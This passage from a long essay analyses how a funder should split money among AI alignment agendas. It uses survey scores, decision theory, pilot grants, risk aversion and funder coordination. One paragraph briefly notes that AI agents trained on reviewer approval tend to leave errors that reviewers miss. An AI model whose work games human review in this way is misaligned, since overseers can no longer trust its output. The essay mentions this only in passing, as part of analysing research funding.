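| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
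| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

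Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to output the information it actually holds. Feature and circuit analysis is interpretability work that traces what individual parts of a network do.

The top area's perfect importance score comes from only three people's ratings. Averages from larger groups are also imprecise. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, and their scores had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Dividing each variance by 12 and taking the square root gives standard errors of about 0.47 and 0.50. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the promise score of 13.06 has a standard error of about 2.5 and a 95 percent interval from about 8 to 18. Within that interval, the area could rank anywhere from about 11th to 71st.

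The raters disagreed widely about the area's importance. An average of 3.92 with a variance of 2.63 is possible only if at least one of them gave it a 1 and several gave it a 5.

The survey's scores are precise enough to distinguish the extremes. Monitoring AI agents scored 8.8 points more than feature and circuit analysis, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. But debate, eliciting latent knowledge, verifiable architectures and iterated amplification scored within 1.5 points of each other. Among those four, a funder who backed only the highest score would give everything to debate, while one who divided the money in proportion to the scores would give each between 24 and 27 percent. In stock portfolios, errors this large often make an optimised split perform worse than an equal one.

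The scores also aren't chances of success, so an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 10. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking about $10 million over two years puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. Different people rated different areas, so some gaps between scores may reflect how generous the raters were. The survey was anonymous, and nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

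### When AI does the research

The survey closed before AI systems could do much of this research themselves. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, who wrote that language models had become able to solve major open problems in many fields over a few months. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI estimated the model output needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, excluding the work of the people who helped turn the arguments into papers.

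Experimental alignment work has also become cheaper, at least where researchers can score progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method and testing it on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

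An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. A 48-hour search by five agents cost about $960, excluding the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

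Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had benchmarks and contrasted them with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which are hard to supervise. AI may therefore have made some agendas much cheaper while barely changing the cost of others.

Researchers disagree about how much cheaper alignment theory will get. Resolution is betting that it will get much cheaper, because models can now do useful mathematics and proofs screen out false progress far better than experiments do. But it concedes that models don't yet judge which theorems to prove as well as the best human researchers do.

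Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers the main bottleneck to be the judgement needed to turn a vague worry about AI into a precise question and to decide whether the question still captures the worry. Africa doesn't expect AI to take over this work within 18 months, and thinks funders should stop paying for capacity to implement ideas.

Some theorists are even more doubtful. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will speed up the team's attempt to build a new theory of minds. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one person thinks many open problems in this area are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agrees. Someone would have to restate the problems so that they are tractable but still relevant to AI.

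The size of the saving can greatly affect the split. Suppose AI makes research on C ten times cheaper and doesn't affect A or B. Under the marginal-value rule with k = 0.5, each agenda's share is proportional to *p*² multiplied by the amount of research a dollar buys. For C, this product rises from 0.01 to 0.10, which raises its share of the money from 7 to 43 percent.

But if half the cost of C is human judgement, free execution only doubles what a dollar buys, and C's share rises to 13 percent. With logarithmic returns, the split stays at 50/33/17 in both cases. The logarithm of 10x is the logarithm of x plus a constant, so cheaper research adds the same benefit however the funder divides the money. For any k above zero, the split also stays the same if all three agendas become cheaper by the same factor.

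### Small grants that buy information

A funder can improve on its first estimates by making small grants to several agendas, then put most of its money into the one with the best results. The economist Richard Nelson's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) makes the classic argument for this. Early estimates of how well a new design will perform are often badly wrong, but the early stages of development improve them and cost much less than the later ones. So it can be worth starting several designs at once and dropping all but the best.

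For example, a funder might think that each of several agendas has a 0.20 chance of working, while the true chances vary around 0.20 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a pilot study of each agenda reveals its true chance, the best of two will average about 0.26, the best of five 0.32 and the best of ten 0.35. Each extra pilot adds less than the one before, so the number worth running depends on what they cost. Pilots also help less when the agendas are similar. If the true chances have a correlation of 0.5, the best of five averages only 0.28.

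Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) considers someone who can investigate options one at a time and stop whenever they like. To apply his rule to the example, suppose a pilot reveals whether an agenda's chance is at the top or the bottom of its defensible range. Running a pilot means giving up 1 million units of benefit, the expected yield of $5 million given to B. The funder will then give $100 million to one agenda it has tested. The probability of each result is set so that the average chance equals the best guess. C's best guess is 0.10 and its range runs from 0 to 0.40, so its chance is at the top with probability 1/4.

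| Agenda | Benefit at top or bottom of range (millions) | Probability of top | Average | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 or 5 | 5/9 | 30 | 48.2 |
| B | 30 or 10 | 1/2 | 20 | 28 |
| C | 40 or 0 | 1/4 | 10 | 36 |

The reservation price is the guaranteed benefit, z, that would leave the funder indifferent between accepting it and paying for the pilot first. A pilot of C would have a one-in-four chance of raising the benefit from z to 40, so z solves 0.25 × (40 − z) = 1, which gives z = 36.

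Weitzman proved that the best plan is to investigate the option with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far is higher than the reservation price of every remaining option. Here the funder tests A and stops if the result is 50. If the result is 5, the funder tests C and stops if that result is 40. Otherwise the funder tests B and funds it. This plan yields about 37 million units on average after paying for the pilots, compared with 30 million for giving everything to A untested.

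C comes before B, although C's average is half of B's, because the funder can abandon C after a bad result and gains a lot from a good one. Even an ambiguity-averse funder might test C, though it wouldn't give C a large grant without testing it first.

Weitzman's rule assumes that results for one option reveal nothing about the others. A and B rest on similar assumptions, so a bad result for A would probably make B look worse too and strengthen the case for testing C next.

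### Neglected ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy with a team working on alignment, wants to test many approaches that few people are pursuing. Its suggestions include copying the mechanisms behind empathy in the human brain and using brain-computer interfaces to map human values. It suspects researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches. The popular agendas may be better than similar approaches but worse than one nobody has tried.

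AE Studio imagines 100 neglected approaches, each with a 1 percent chance of being crucial. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99 percent.

AE Studio assumed for simplicity that the approaches were independent, but its result depends heavily on that assumption. The approaches might all require the same condition, such as good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. If it doesn't carry over, all but one of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compared are vulnerable. Suppose such a condition has a 20 percent chance of holding and, if it holds, each approach has a 5 percent chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the 100 is crucial falls to 20 percent, and increasing the number of approaches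 to 1,000 would barely raise it.

The 1 percent figure is also an assumption. If each approach had a 0.1 percent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of 100 was crucial would be about 10 percent, even if the chances were independent. The funder would still have to find that approach. Dividing $100 million equally would give each team $1 million, which may not be enough to show that an idea works.

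AE Studio has a point about variety, and it describes its list as first guesses that may be wrong. But ideas do better in the calculation if they would fail for different reasons, and a neglected idea can still share its main weakness with all the others.

### Weak feedback and few rounds

A pilot is useful only if it is accurate enough to change the funder's decision. Suppose the funder tests A and plans to give the money to B, untested, if the result is bad. A pilot that is right 70 percent of the time is worthless even if it is free, because after a bad result A would still have an expected benefit of 20.7 million units, slightly more than B's 20 million. The pilot has to be right more than 71 percent of the time to change the decision, and about 76 percent of the time to be worth its cost.

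Alignment pilots may well fall short of that, because researchers can test only stand-ins for safety. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could make the problem worse. Training rewards them for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat each other's mistakes. A funder could learn much less from 100 cheap AI-run pilots than from 100 independent ones.

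Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how successfully Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions test whether Resolution can use more money, which is much easier to check than whether its research will make AI systems safe.

New teams also take time to build. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, but Resolution expects to take two years to reach 40 to 80 staff. Jacob Tsimerman's institute also got its grant quickly, but its first full research semester will begin in January 2027, four months after the institute's announcement, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time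 to hire and plan.

There may be little time to find out which agendas work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In early 2026, central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. None of the forecast dates has arrived, so nobody knows how accurate the forecasters are.

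According to Resolution, superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will get "very few cycles" before then. Funders have the same problem, because a pilot delays the main grant.

In the example, the best plan depends on how much of the main grant's benefit the funder loses with each round of waiting. The funder can now skip testing B, because if A and C both fail, B is the best option left whatever a pilot would show. If the funder loses less than about 5 percent per round, it should test A first, then C if A fails. Between about 5 and 18 percent, it should test A and C at once, as Nelson recommended. Above 18 percent, it should give everything to A immediately.

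A funder might think that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in any given year and that alignment research will be useless afterwards. The funder would then lose about 18 percent of the expected benefit by waiting six months. Pilots would be worthwhile only if they produced results in less than about six months, which is quick for any research and especially for theory.

Short timelines also make some agendas less likely to work. Gillen expects the agent foundations team's work, and most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. Suppose C has a 0.20 chance of working if superintelligence is more than ten years away and no chance otherwise, and the funder considers the two cases equally likely. C's overall chance is then 0.10, as before. If new forecasts reduced the chance of a long wait from 50 to 25 percent, C's chance would fall to 0.05 and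 its share under logarithmic returns would fall from 17 to 9 percent, even though the funder had learned nothing new about C itself.

Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across different timelines. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A funder could then recalculate its split without waiting for its next annual review.

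## Whether a funder should be averse to risk, and over whose money

If returns are constant, a funder who doesn't mind risk gives all $100 million in the example to A and accepts a 70 percent chance of achieving nothing. A funder using the mean-variance rule with L = 5 gives nearly half to C. Better evidence about the agendas wouldn't settle which funder is right, because the two can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk to take.

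The case against risk aversion starts from Karnofsky's point that a funder whose grants all fail suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. The people the research was meant to protect do lose something, but it makes no difference to them whose grant failed. If only the total good done matters, a funder should accept a lower chance of success whenever the possible success is large enough to make up for it.

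Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, separates choices about one's own life from choices that affect other people, and argues that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. In simple cases, that means giving to only one charity.

The same distinction can support the opposite conclusion. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the claim that we should follow other people's attitudes to risk when we choose for them, and be cautious if we don't know those attitudes. Nobody can ask future people, so a funder who accepted the claim would have to be cautious on their behalf. This wouldn't obviously help alignment research. Some have used the claim to argue that preventing extinction is less desirable than it seems, because a long future could also go very badly.

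### Giving small chances less weight

Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a rational person can be cautious without disliking variance as such. To value a gamble, the person starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of that probability.

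With squared probabilities, a dollar given to A is worth 0.30² = 0.09. If the funder could split the dollar between two independent agendas, each with a 0.30 chance, it would have a 0.51 chance of at least half a unit and a 0.09 chance of a whole one. The split would be worth 0.5 × 0.51² + 0.5 × 0.09², or about 0.134, so the funder should diversify.

In the example, however, A's better chance outweighs the benefit of spreading. An equal split among A, B and C is worth only 0.067, and no split beats the 0.09 from giving everything to A. The funder would have to raise the probabilities to a power of about 3.2, instead of 2, before it moved any money out of A. A funder using the mean-variance rule with L = 2 also values giving everything to A at 0.09 per dollar, yet it moves $47 million elsewhere. So two funders who are equally cautious about A may disagree about diversifying.

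In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy compared charitable projects under several kinds of aversion. A donor might most want to avoid the worst states of the world, spending that does no good, or projects whose probabilities are ambiguous. The table shows some of the results for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and for two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The risky project has the higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

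| Project | Risk neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and −5 means a result worse than −100,000. The units differ between columns, so it is best to compare scores within a column. These figures assume that the existential-risk projects' effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

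A donor who fears the worst outcomes picks the risky project, as a risk-neutral donor does, but one who fears making no difference rejects both existential-risk projects and buys bednets.

Even a little of that fear may be enough to rule out donating to existential-risk projects. Suppose someone would choose saving 10 people for certain over a gamble on saving 1,000 unless the gamble had at least a 3 percent chance of success, where a risk-neutral person would accept 1 percent. Duffy's model suggests that this cautious person shouldn't donate to any of the existential-risk projects in the study. If the weights are powers of the probabilities, this attitude corresponds to a power of only about 1.3. A funder this cautious might leave alignment altogether, but as long as it stayed, it would have no reason to take money away from A.

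The scores depend heavily on what counts as making a difference. The table includes only catastrophes that a project actually prevents or causes. If lowering the probability of a catastrophe also counts, the conservative project scores 4 even for a donor who strongly dislikes ambiguity, while the risky one scores −5.

All these scores are fragile. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that when a related model allowed for a long future, 150,000 simulated outcomes weren't enough to show whether an existential-risk project's expected value was positive or negative. The sign kept changing between runs, and the estimates stabilized only after billions of simulations. By default, the model also includes a nontrivial chance that work on AI risk makes things worse.

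### Caring about one's own difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to be better. One of their examples uses a coin toss, but an even chance that alignment is easy or hard works equally well. The numbers represent how good the world turns out to be.

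| Funder's choice | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fund nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Fund a general agenda | 20 | 10 |
| Fund an agenda for the hard case | 10 | 21 |

The general agenda adds 10 whatever happens. The hard-case agenda adds nothing if alignment is easy and 21 if it is hard, so a funder who fears making no difference may prefer the general one. If the funder values its contribution by the square root of its size, it will choose the general agenda unless the hard-case agenda adds more than 40 in the hard case.

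The general agenda leads to a world worth 10 or 20 with equal chances, and the hard-case agenda leads to one worth 10 or 21, also with equal chances. The hard-case agenda stochastically dominates the general one, because it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose it, however much they dislike risk.

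The conflict is sharper when there are several funders. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, say the equivalent of 0.1 lives. The risky one saves either nobody or four people, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If both fear making no difference, they may both choose the safe project and save a net 3.8 lives, when both choosing the risky one would certainly have saved four. Two alignment funders who knew that exactly one of two agendas would work could make the same mistake.

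Aversion to ambiguity can have the same effect. Suppose two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red, so that exactly one of them wins if they choose the same urn. A winning bet saves ten lives if they know the urn's contents, and slightly more if they don't. If both avoid the unknown urn because they dislike ambiguity in their own results, they are certain to save fewer lives together than if both had chosen it.

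Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences partly want their own lives to be more meaningful. They don't call this motive wrong, but they distinguish it from benevolence. It seems a weak justification for an institution that spends money on behalf of others. A funder could instead justify the preferences by saying that it knows much more about what its grants add than about how good the world will be. That is true, but the funder in the alignment example still knows enough to see that help matters more in the hard case.

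Aversion to bad outcomes avoids these objections, but it may change fewer decisions than expected. How good the world turns out to be depends mostly on things no single funder controls. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that enough uncertainty about these background factors can make the options with the highest expected value stochastically dominant too, so even a very cautious person should choose them.

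The safe project saves 1.9 lives, and the risky one saves either zero or four. The risky project gives at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total if the number of lives saved for other reasons follows a double exponential distribution and lies 20 away from its centre on average. This distribution falls off at the same rate on both sides of its centre. With a bell curve, the risky project never would, because very bad totals would be so rare from other causes alone that the risky project would make them relatively much more common.

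The argument also requires the background, meaning how well the world will go without the funder, to be independent of whether the project succeeds. This may not hold for alignment, because the difficulty of the problem affects both the background and which agendas will work.

### The field's money

Dickens argued that small altruistic investors should try to improve the combined portfolio of all altruists. The same reasoning applies to grants. If a funder wants alignment solved and doesn't mind who pays for it, what matters is how the whole field's money is divided.

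Suppose other funders have given $700 million to A, $250 million to B and $50 million to C. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of funding an agenda is its chance of working divided by the total it has received. Per million dollars, this is 0.30/700 = 0.0004 for A, 0.20/250 = 0.0008 for B and 0.10/50 = 0.002 for C. The next dollar does almost five times as much good in C as in A, although A is three times as likely to work.

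The funder should give to C until C's marginal value falls to B's, which takes $75 million. It should then divide the remaining $25 million two to one between B and C. The resulting 0/17/83 split adds about 50 percent more expected benefit than 50/33/17 would. A gets nothing because it already has more than half of the field's $1.1 billion.

The table compares the split a funder would choose if it ignored everyone else's money with the split it would choose if it counted the other $1 billion.

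| Rule | Own $100 million only | Counting the field's money |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, constant returns | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Risk neutral, k = 0.5 | 64/29/7 | 7/64/29 |
| Risk neutral, logarithmic returns | 50/33/17 | 0/17/83 |
| Mean-variance, L = 2 | 53/18/30 | 0/0/100 |

Only a funder who expects constant returns and doesn't mind risk can ignore other funders. The mean-variance funder gives everything to C because the field is already heavily exposed to the risk that A and B share. So a funder who is averse to risk in the field's results may make a grant that looks reckless by itself, with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

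If every funder applied 50/33/17 to its own budget from now on, the field would never fully correct its imbalance. A would always have $200 million more than half the total, while B would be $83 million short of its target share and C $117 million short. After another $1 billion, the field's split would still be 60/29/11. If new money went only to B and C, the field would reach 50/33/17 after $400 million.

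All this assumes that the earlier grants still affect what the next dollar buys, which is less likely if they paid for research that is now out of date. The funder also has to know how much each agenda has received. The large funders don't appear to publish this, so the funder would have to estimate the totals from individual grants.

### Funders who respond to one another

The field's existing split is a poor guide if other funders are about to change it. Suppose ten funders with $100 million each all see the same gap and split their money 0/17/83 at the same time. C ends up with $883 million out of $2 billion when it should have $333 million, and this surplus is much larger than the original shortage.

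Funders could avoid this by waiting to see what others do, but everyone may wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from 2014, describes a case in which Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can give elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their intentions. In *Philanthropic coordination*, two donors share a favourite charity but disagree about the next best. If each funds their second choice and leaves the favourite to the other, the favourite gets nothing. Agenda A could also go unfunded because everyone thinks it most likely to work.

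GiveWell faced this problem with the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million in total, while a donor who planned to give $1 million wanted it to raise $8.3 million. Because the donor had shared this plan, GiveWell could recommend $1 million less to other donors and keep the total at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, the total would have been $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, partly so that donors wouldn't regret sharing their plans.

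The field-wide calculation gives other funders the same incentive to keep quiet. If another funder gives C $50 million first, the funder following the logarithmic rule changes its own split from 0/17/83 to 0/50/50. C's total rises by only $17 million, and the other $33 million in effect goes to B, which the other funder may not want.

In *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell compared three policies for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever funding gaps remained, but this would discourage individual donors, because their gifts would only reduce the amount it gave. It could match their gifts, but donors would then control how it divided its money. GiveWell chose a third policy, under which Good Ventures would commit in advance to cover all of the most valuable gaps and half of the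 others. This left some good opportunities unfunded in order to preserve other donors' incentive to give. A year later, GiveWell replaced the policy with a budget that didn't depend on the size of the gaps.

Adjusting to other funders' grants works better when the funders agree. *On the private provision of public goods* proves that, under very weak assumptions, voluntary contributions to a public good have a single equilibrium, a set of gifts that no contributor would want to change given the others' gifts. Small transfers of wealth between contributors don't change the total given. Something similar holds for two funders with $550 million each who accept the best guesses, expect logarithmic returns and start from an unfunded field. Together they should give $550 million to A, $367 million to B and $183 million to C. If one insists on giving $500 million to A and $50 million to B, the other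 has enough money to restore those totals by giving $50 million to A, $317 million to B and $183 million to C.

*Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) models donors who repeatedly revise their gifts after seeing everyone else's. Each donor wants the charities they support to receive money in certain proportions, and their satisfaction depends only on the charity that is most underfunded relative to those proportions. Under these assumptions, the overall split converges to a single equilibrium.

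In one of the paper's examples, ten donors have $30 each. They all support one popular charity, and each also supports a different small charity half as much. If every donor divides their own $30 two to one, the popular charity gets $200 and each small one gets $10. In equilibrium, each donor gives $5 to the popular charity and $25 to their small one. The popular charity then gets $50 and each small one gets $25, which is the two-to-one ratio every donor wanted.

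When funders disagree about the chances, responding to each other's grants can do harm. Suppose the field has only two funders, with $100 million each, and returns are logarithmic. One accepts the best guesses of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. The other agrees about B but gives A 0.10 and C 0.30. If each ignores the other and divides its money in proportion to its own credences, every agenda gets about $67 million.

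If each funder responds to the other's grants, the first stops funding C because the second will fund it, and the second stops funding A for the same reason. They end up giving 75/25/0 and 0/25/75, which leaves A and C with $75 million each and B with only $50 million. By each funder's own estimates, this is as bad as wasting about $3.4 million of their combined money, but neither can do better by changing only its own grants.

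Greaves and colleagues show that people with the same aims can end up in a prisoner's dilemma like this through different credences or just different degrees of risk aversion. In one of their cases, each of two people, one risk-averse and one risk-neutral, does what seems best to them whatever the other does, and together they are certain to save fewer lives than they could have. The two alignment funders could avoid their loss by agreeing in advance to give B $33 million each, but each would need to trust the other not to move the money later.

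## Whether fixed shares can be defended

The table shows how the main rules would divide the $100 million, in millions of dollars, and the main factor behind each result. Returns are constant unless otherwise noted, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Rule | A/B/C | What drives the split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 100/0/0 | A has the best chance of working |
| Marginal value, k = 0.5 | 64/29/7 | Returns diminish slowly |
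| Marginal value, logarithmic returns | 50/33/17 | Each doubling of the money adds the same benefit |
| Marginal value, logarithmic returns, counting the field's other $1 billion | 0/17/83 | Other funders have already paid for A |
| Risk-weighted, squared probabilities | 100/0/0 | A's better chance outweighs the benefit of spreading |
| Mean-variance, L = 2 | 53/18/30 | The funder dislikes variance, and A and B are correlated |
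| Mean-variance, all chances set to 0.20 | 29/29/43 | The funder has no ranking but knows about the correlation |
| Maxmin, separate ranges | 0/100/0 | All three chances can be at their lowest together |
| Maxmin, total error of 0.3 to 0.6 | 33/33/33 | A limited error could fall on any agenda |
| Minimax regret | 51/16/33 | The top of each range counts, and the best guess doesn't |
| Ambiguity-averse, T = 50 | 27/73/0 | Experts agree most about B |
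| Kelly, one winner | 50/33/17 | Exactly one agenda will work |
| Kelly, correlated agendas | 20/0/0, with 79 saved | Ending up with nothing is infinitely bad |

Depending on the rule, A and B each get anything from nothing to the whole budget, and C gets up to 83 percent. No split that a funder sets in advance can fit all these rules, so anyone defending fixed shares has to defend the assumptions behind one row of the table or give a reason that doesn't depend on the table.

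### Equal shares and the problem of counting

The cleanest argument for equal shares applies when an investor has no reason to prefer one asset to another. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, considers an investor whose beliefs would stay the same if any two assets swapped names. Every asset then has the same expected return and variance, and every pair has the same covariance. If the expected return is positive, the investor should hold the same amount of each asset, however much they dislike risk.

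Few funders know so little that they could swap any two agendas without changing their beliefs. A funder might give agendas A, B and C a 0.20 chance each but know that A and B rest on similar assumptions. That funder could swap A and B without changing their beliefs, but not B and C, so ignorance supports equal shares for A and B but doesn't determine how much C should get.

What the funder treats as alike also matters. Noguer i Alonso shows that an investor who knows each asset's standard deviation, and has the same beliefs about every asset's return per unit of standard deviation, should hold assets in inverse proportion to their standard deviations. This rule would split the money 27/31/42 among the three agendas. C would get the most because it nearly always fails and so has the lowest standard deviation, which is a poor reason to fund it.

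A more practical problem is deciding what counts as one agenda. If A, B and C get equal shares, A and B together receive 67 percent of the money. If the funder instead counts A and B as one family and divides the money equally between families, they receive 50 percent together and C's share rises from 33 to 50 percent, even though the funder has learned nothing new about any of them.

With equal shares, the amount an agenda receives depends on how the list is drawn up. Dividing $100 million equally among the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's survey would give each about $1.4 million, and an agenda that the compilers listed as two would get twice as much. Equal shares did well in financial tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, but those tests used standard lists of industries, countries and groups of companies. They don't show how a funder should draw up its own list.

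In a comment under *The train to crazy town* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell discussed a similar question, how to divide resources among moral outlooks, and said he would add a separate category only when a deeper principle was at stake. An alignment funder could adopt a similar rule and count two agendas separately only when they rely on different assumptions. This is sensible, but it requires the funder to know something about the agendas, and the argument for equal shares was that the funder lacked such knowledge.

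### What the wrong shares cost

Equal shares may still be good enough if mistakes are cheap. With logarithmic returns, a funder can work out what they cost.

Let *q* be an agenda's chance of working divided by the sum of all three chances, which gives 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. If the budget is M and an agenda's share is *s*, the expected benefit is

0.6 × (ln M + the sum of *q* ln *s*).

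The best shares are equal to *q*. Using other shares lowers the amount in brackets by

D = the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*s*).

D, the relative entropy, measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero when they match. Cutting the budget from M to M × e^(−D) would also lower the amount in brackets by D, so using the wrong shares is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the budget.

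For equal shares, D is ½ ln(1.5) + ⅓ ln(1) + ⅙ ln(0.5), or about 0.087, which is equivalent to losing about 8 percent of the budget. The table gives the equivalent loss for several splits if 50/33/17 is the right one.

| Split | Relative entropy | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 42/33/25 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 64/29/7 | 0.067 | 6% |
| 33/33/33 | 0.087 | 8% |
| 53/18/30 | 0.088 | 8% |
| 25/25/50 | 0.259 | 23% |
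| 90/5/5 | 0.539 | 42% |

A moderate error in the shares does little harm because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The 42/33/25 split is halfway between equal shares and the right ones, so it loses only about a quarter as much as equal shares do. Noguer i Alonso proves something similar for simple investment rules, concluding that they are never optimal but rarely costly.

Extreme splits are harder to defend. Most of the damage from 90/5/5 comes from giving B 5 percent when it should have 33, and the rest from giving C 5 percent when it should have 17. How the funder counts agendas also matters, since equal shares by family do almost three times as much damage as equal shares by agenda.

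*Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) shows that the same quantity measures the growth a gambler at Kelly's racetrack loses by betting in the wrong proportions. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) adds that a gambler makes money only if their estimates are closer to the true probabilities than the bookmaker's are. Similarly, a funder who divides money by its own estimates does better than it would with equal shares only if those estimates are closer to the truth than equal probabilities are. With logarithmic returns, a funder who believes the probabilities are 90/5/5 when they are 50/33/17 would do much better with equal shares.

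Fixed shares look worse if returns diminish more slowly. At k = 0.5, equal shares cost the equivalent of 14 percent of the budget. With constant returns they cost a third of it, because giving $67 million to A would achieve as much as dividing $100 million equally.

### Shares in proportion to credence

Logarithmic returns and a single winner both lead to shares in proportion to each agenda's chance of working. Some philosophers reach proportional shares without either assumption.

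Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for children in distant countries and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive for her to divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

They don't think this works everywhere. In another of their cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone unsure how much a canary's life counts has enough bricks to block one shaft and save every animal in it. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would save none of the animals. Similarly, if each alignment agenda needed $60 million to achieve anything, the 50/33/17 split would waste the funder's whole budget.

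Kaczmarek and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about values from uncertainty about facts. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but two moral theories may have no common unit. Jane therefore can't easily calculate which charity has the higher expected value, which makes dividing the money attractive. Whether A or C will help make AI systems safe is mostly a question of fact, so a funder can compare their expected benefits directly. This makes Jane's reason a weak one for dividing money among alignment agendas.

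Coefficient Giving's current *Worldview Diversification* page bases its case mainly on the same lack of a common unit. The organisation divides money among worldviews by how credible it finds them, without a precise formula, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Like Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan, this reasoning is little help in choosing among alignment agendas.

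An exception applies when people want different things from alignment research. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover and someone who mainly fears a government using AI to seize power may not agree on how to compare results. Proportional shares make more sense for their two causes than for two methods of preventing a takeover.

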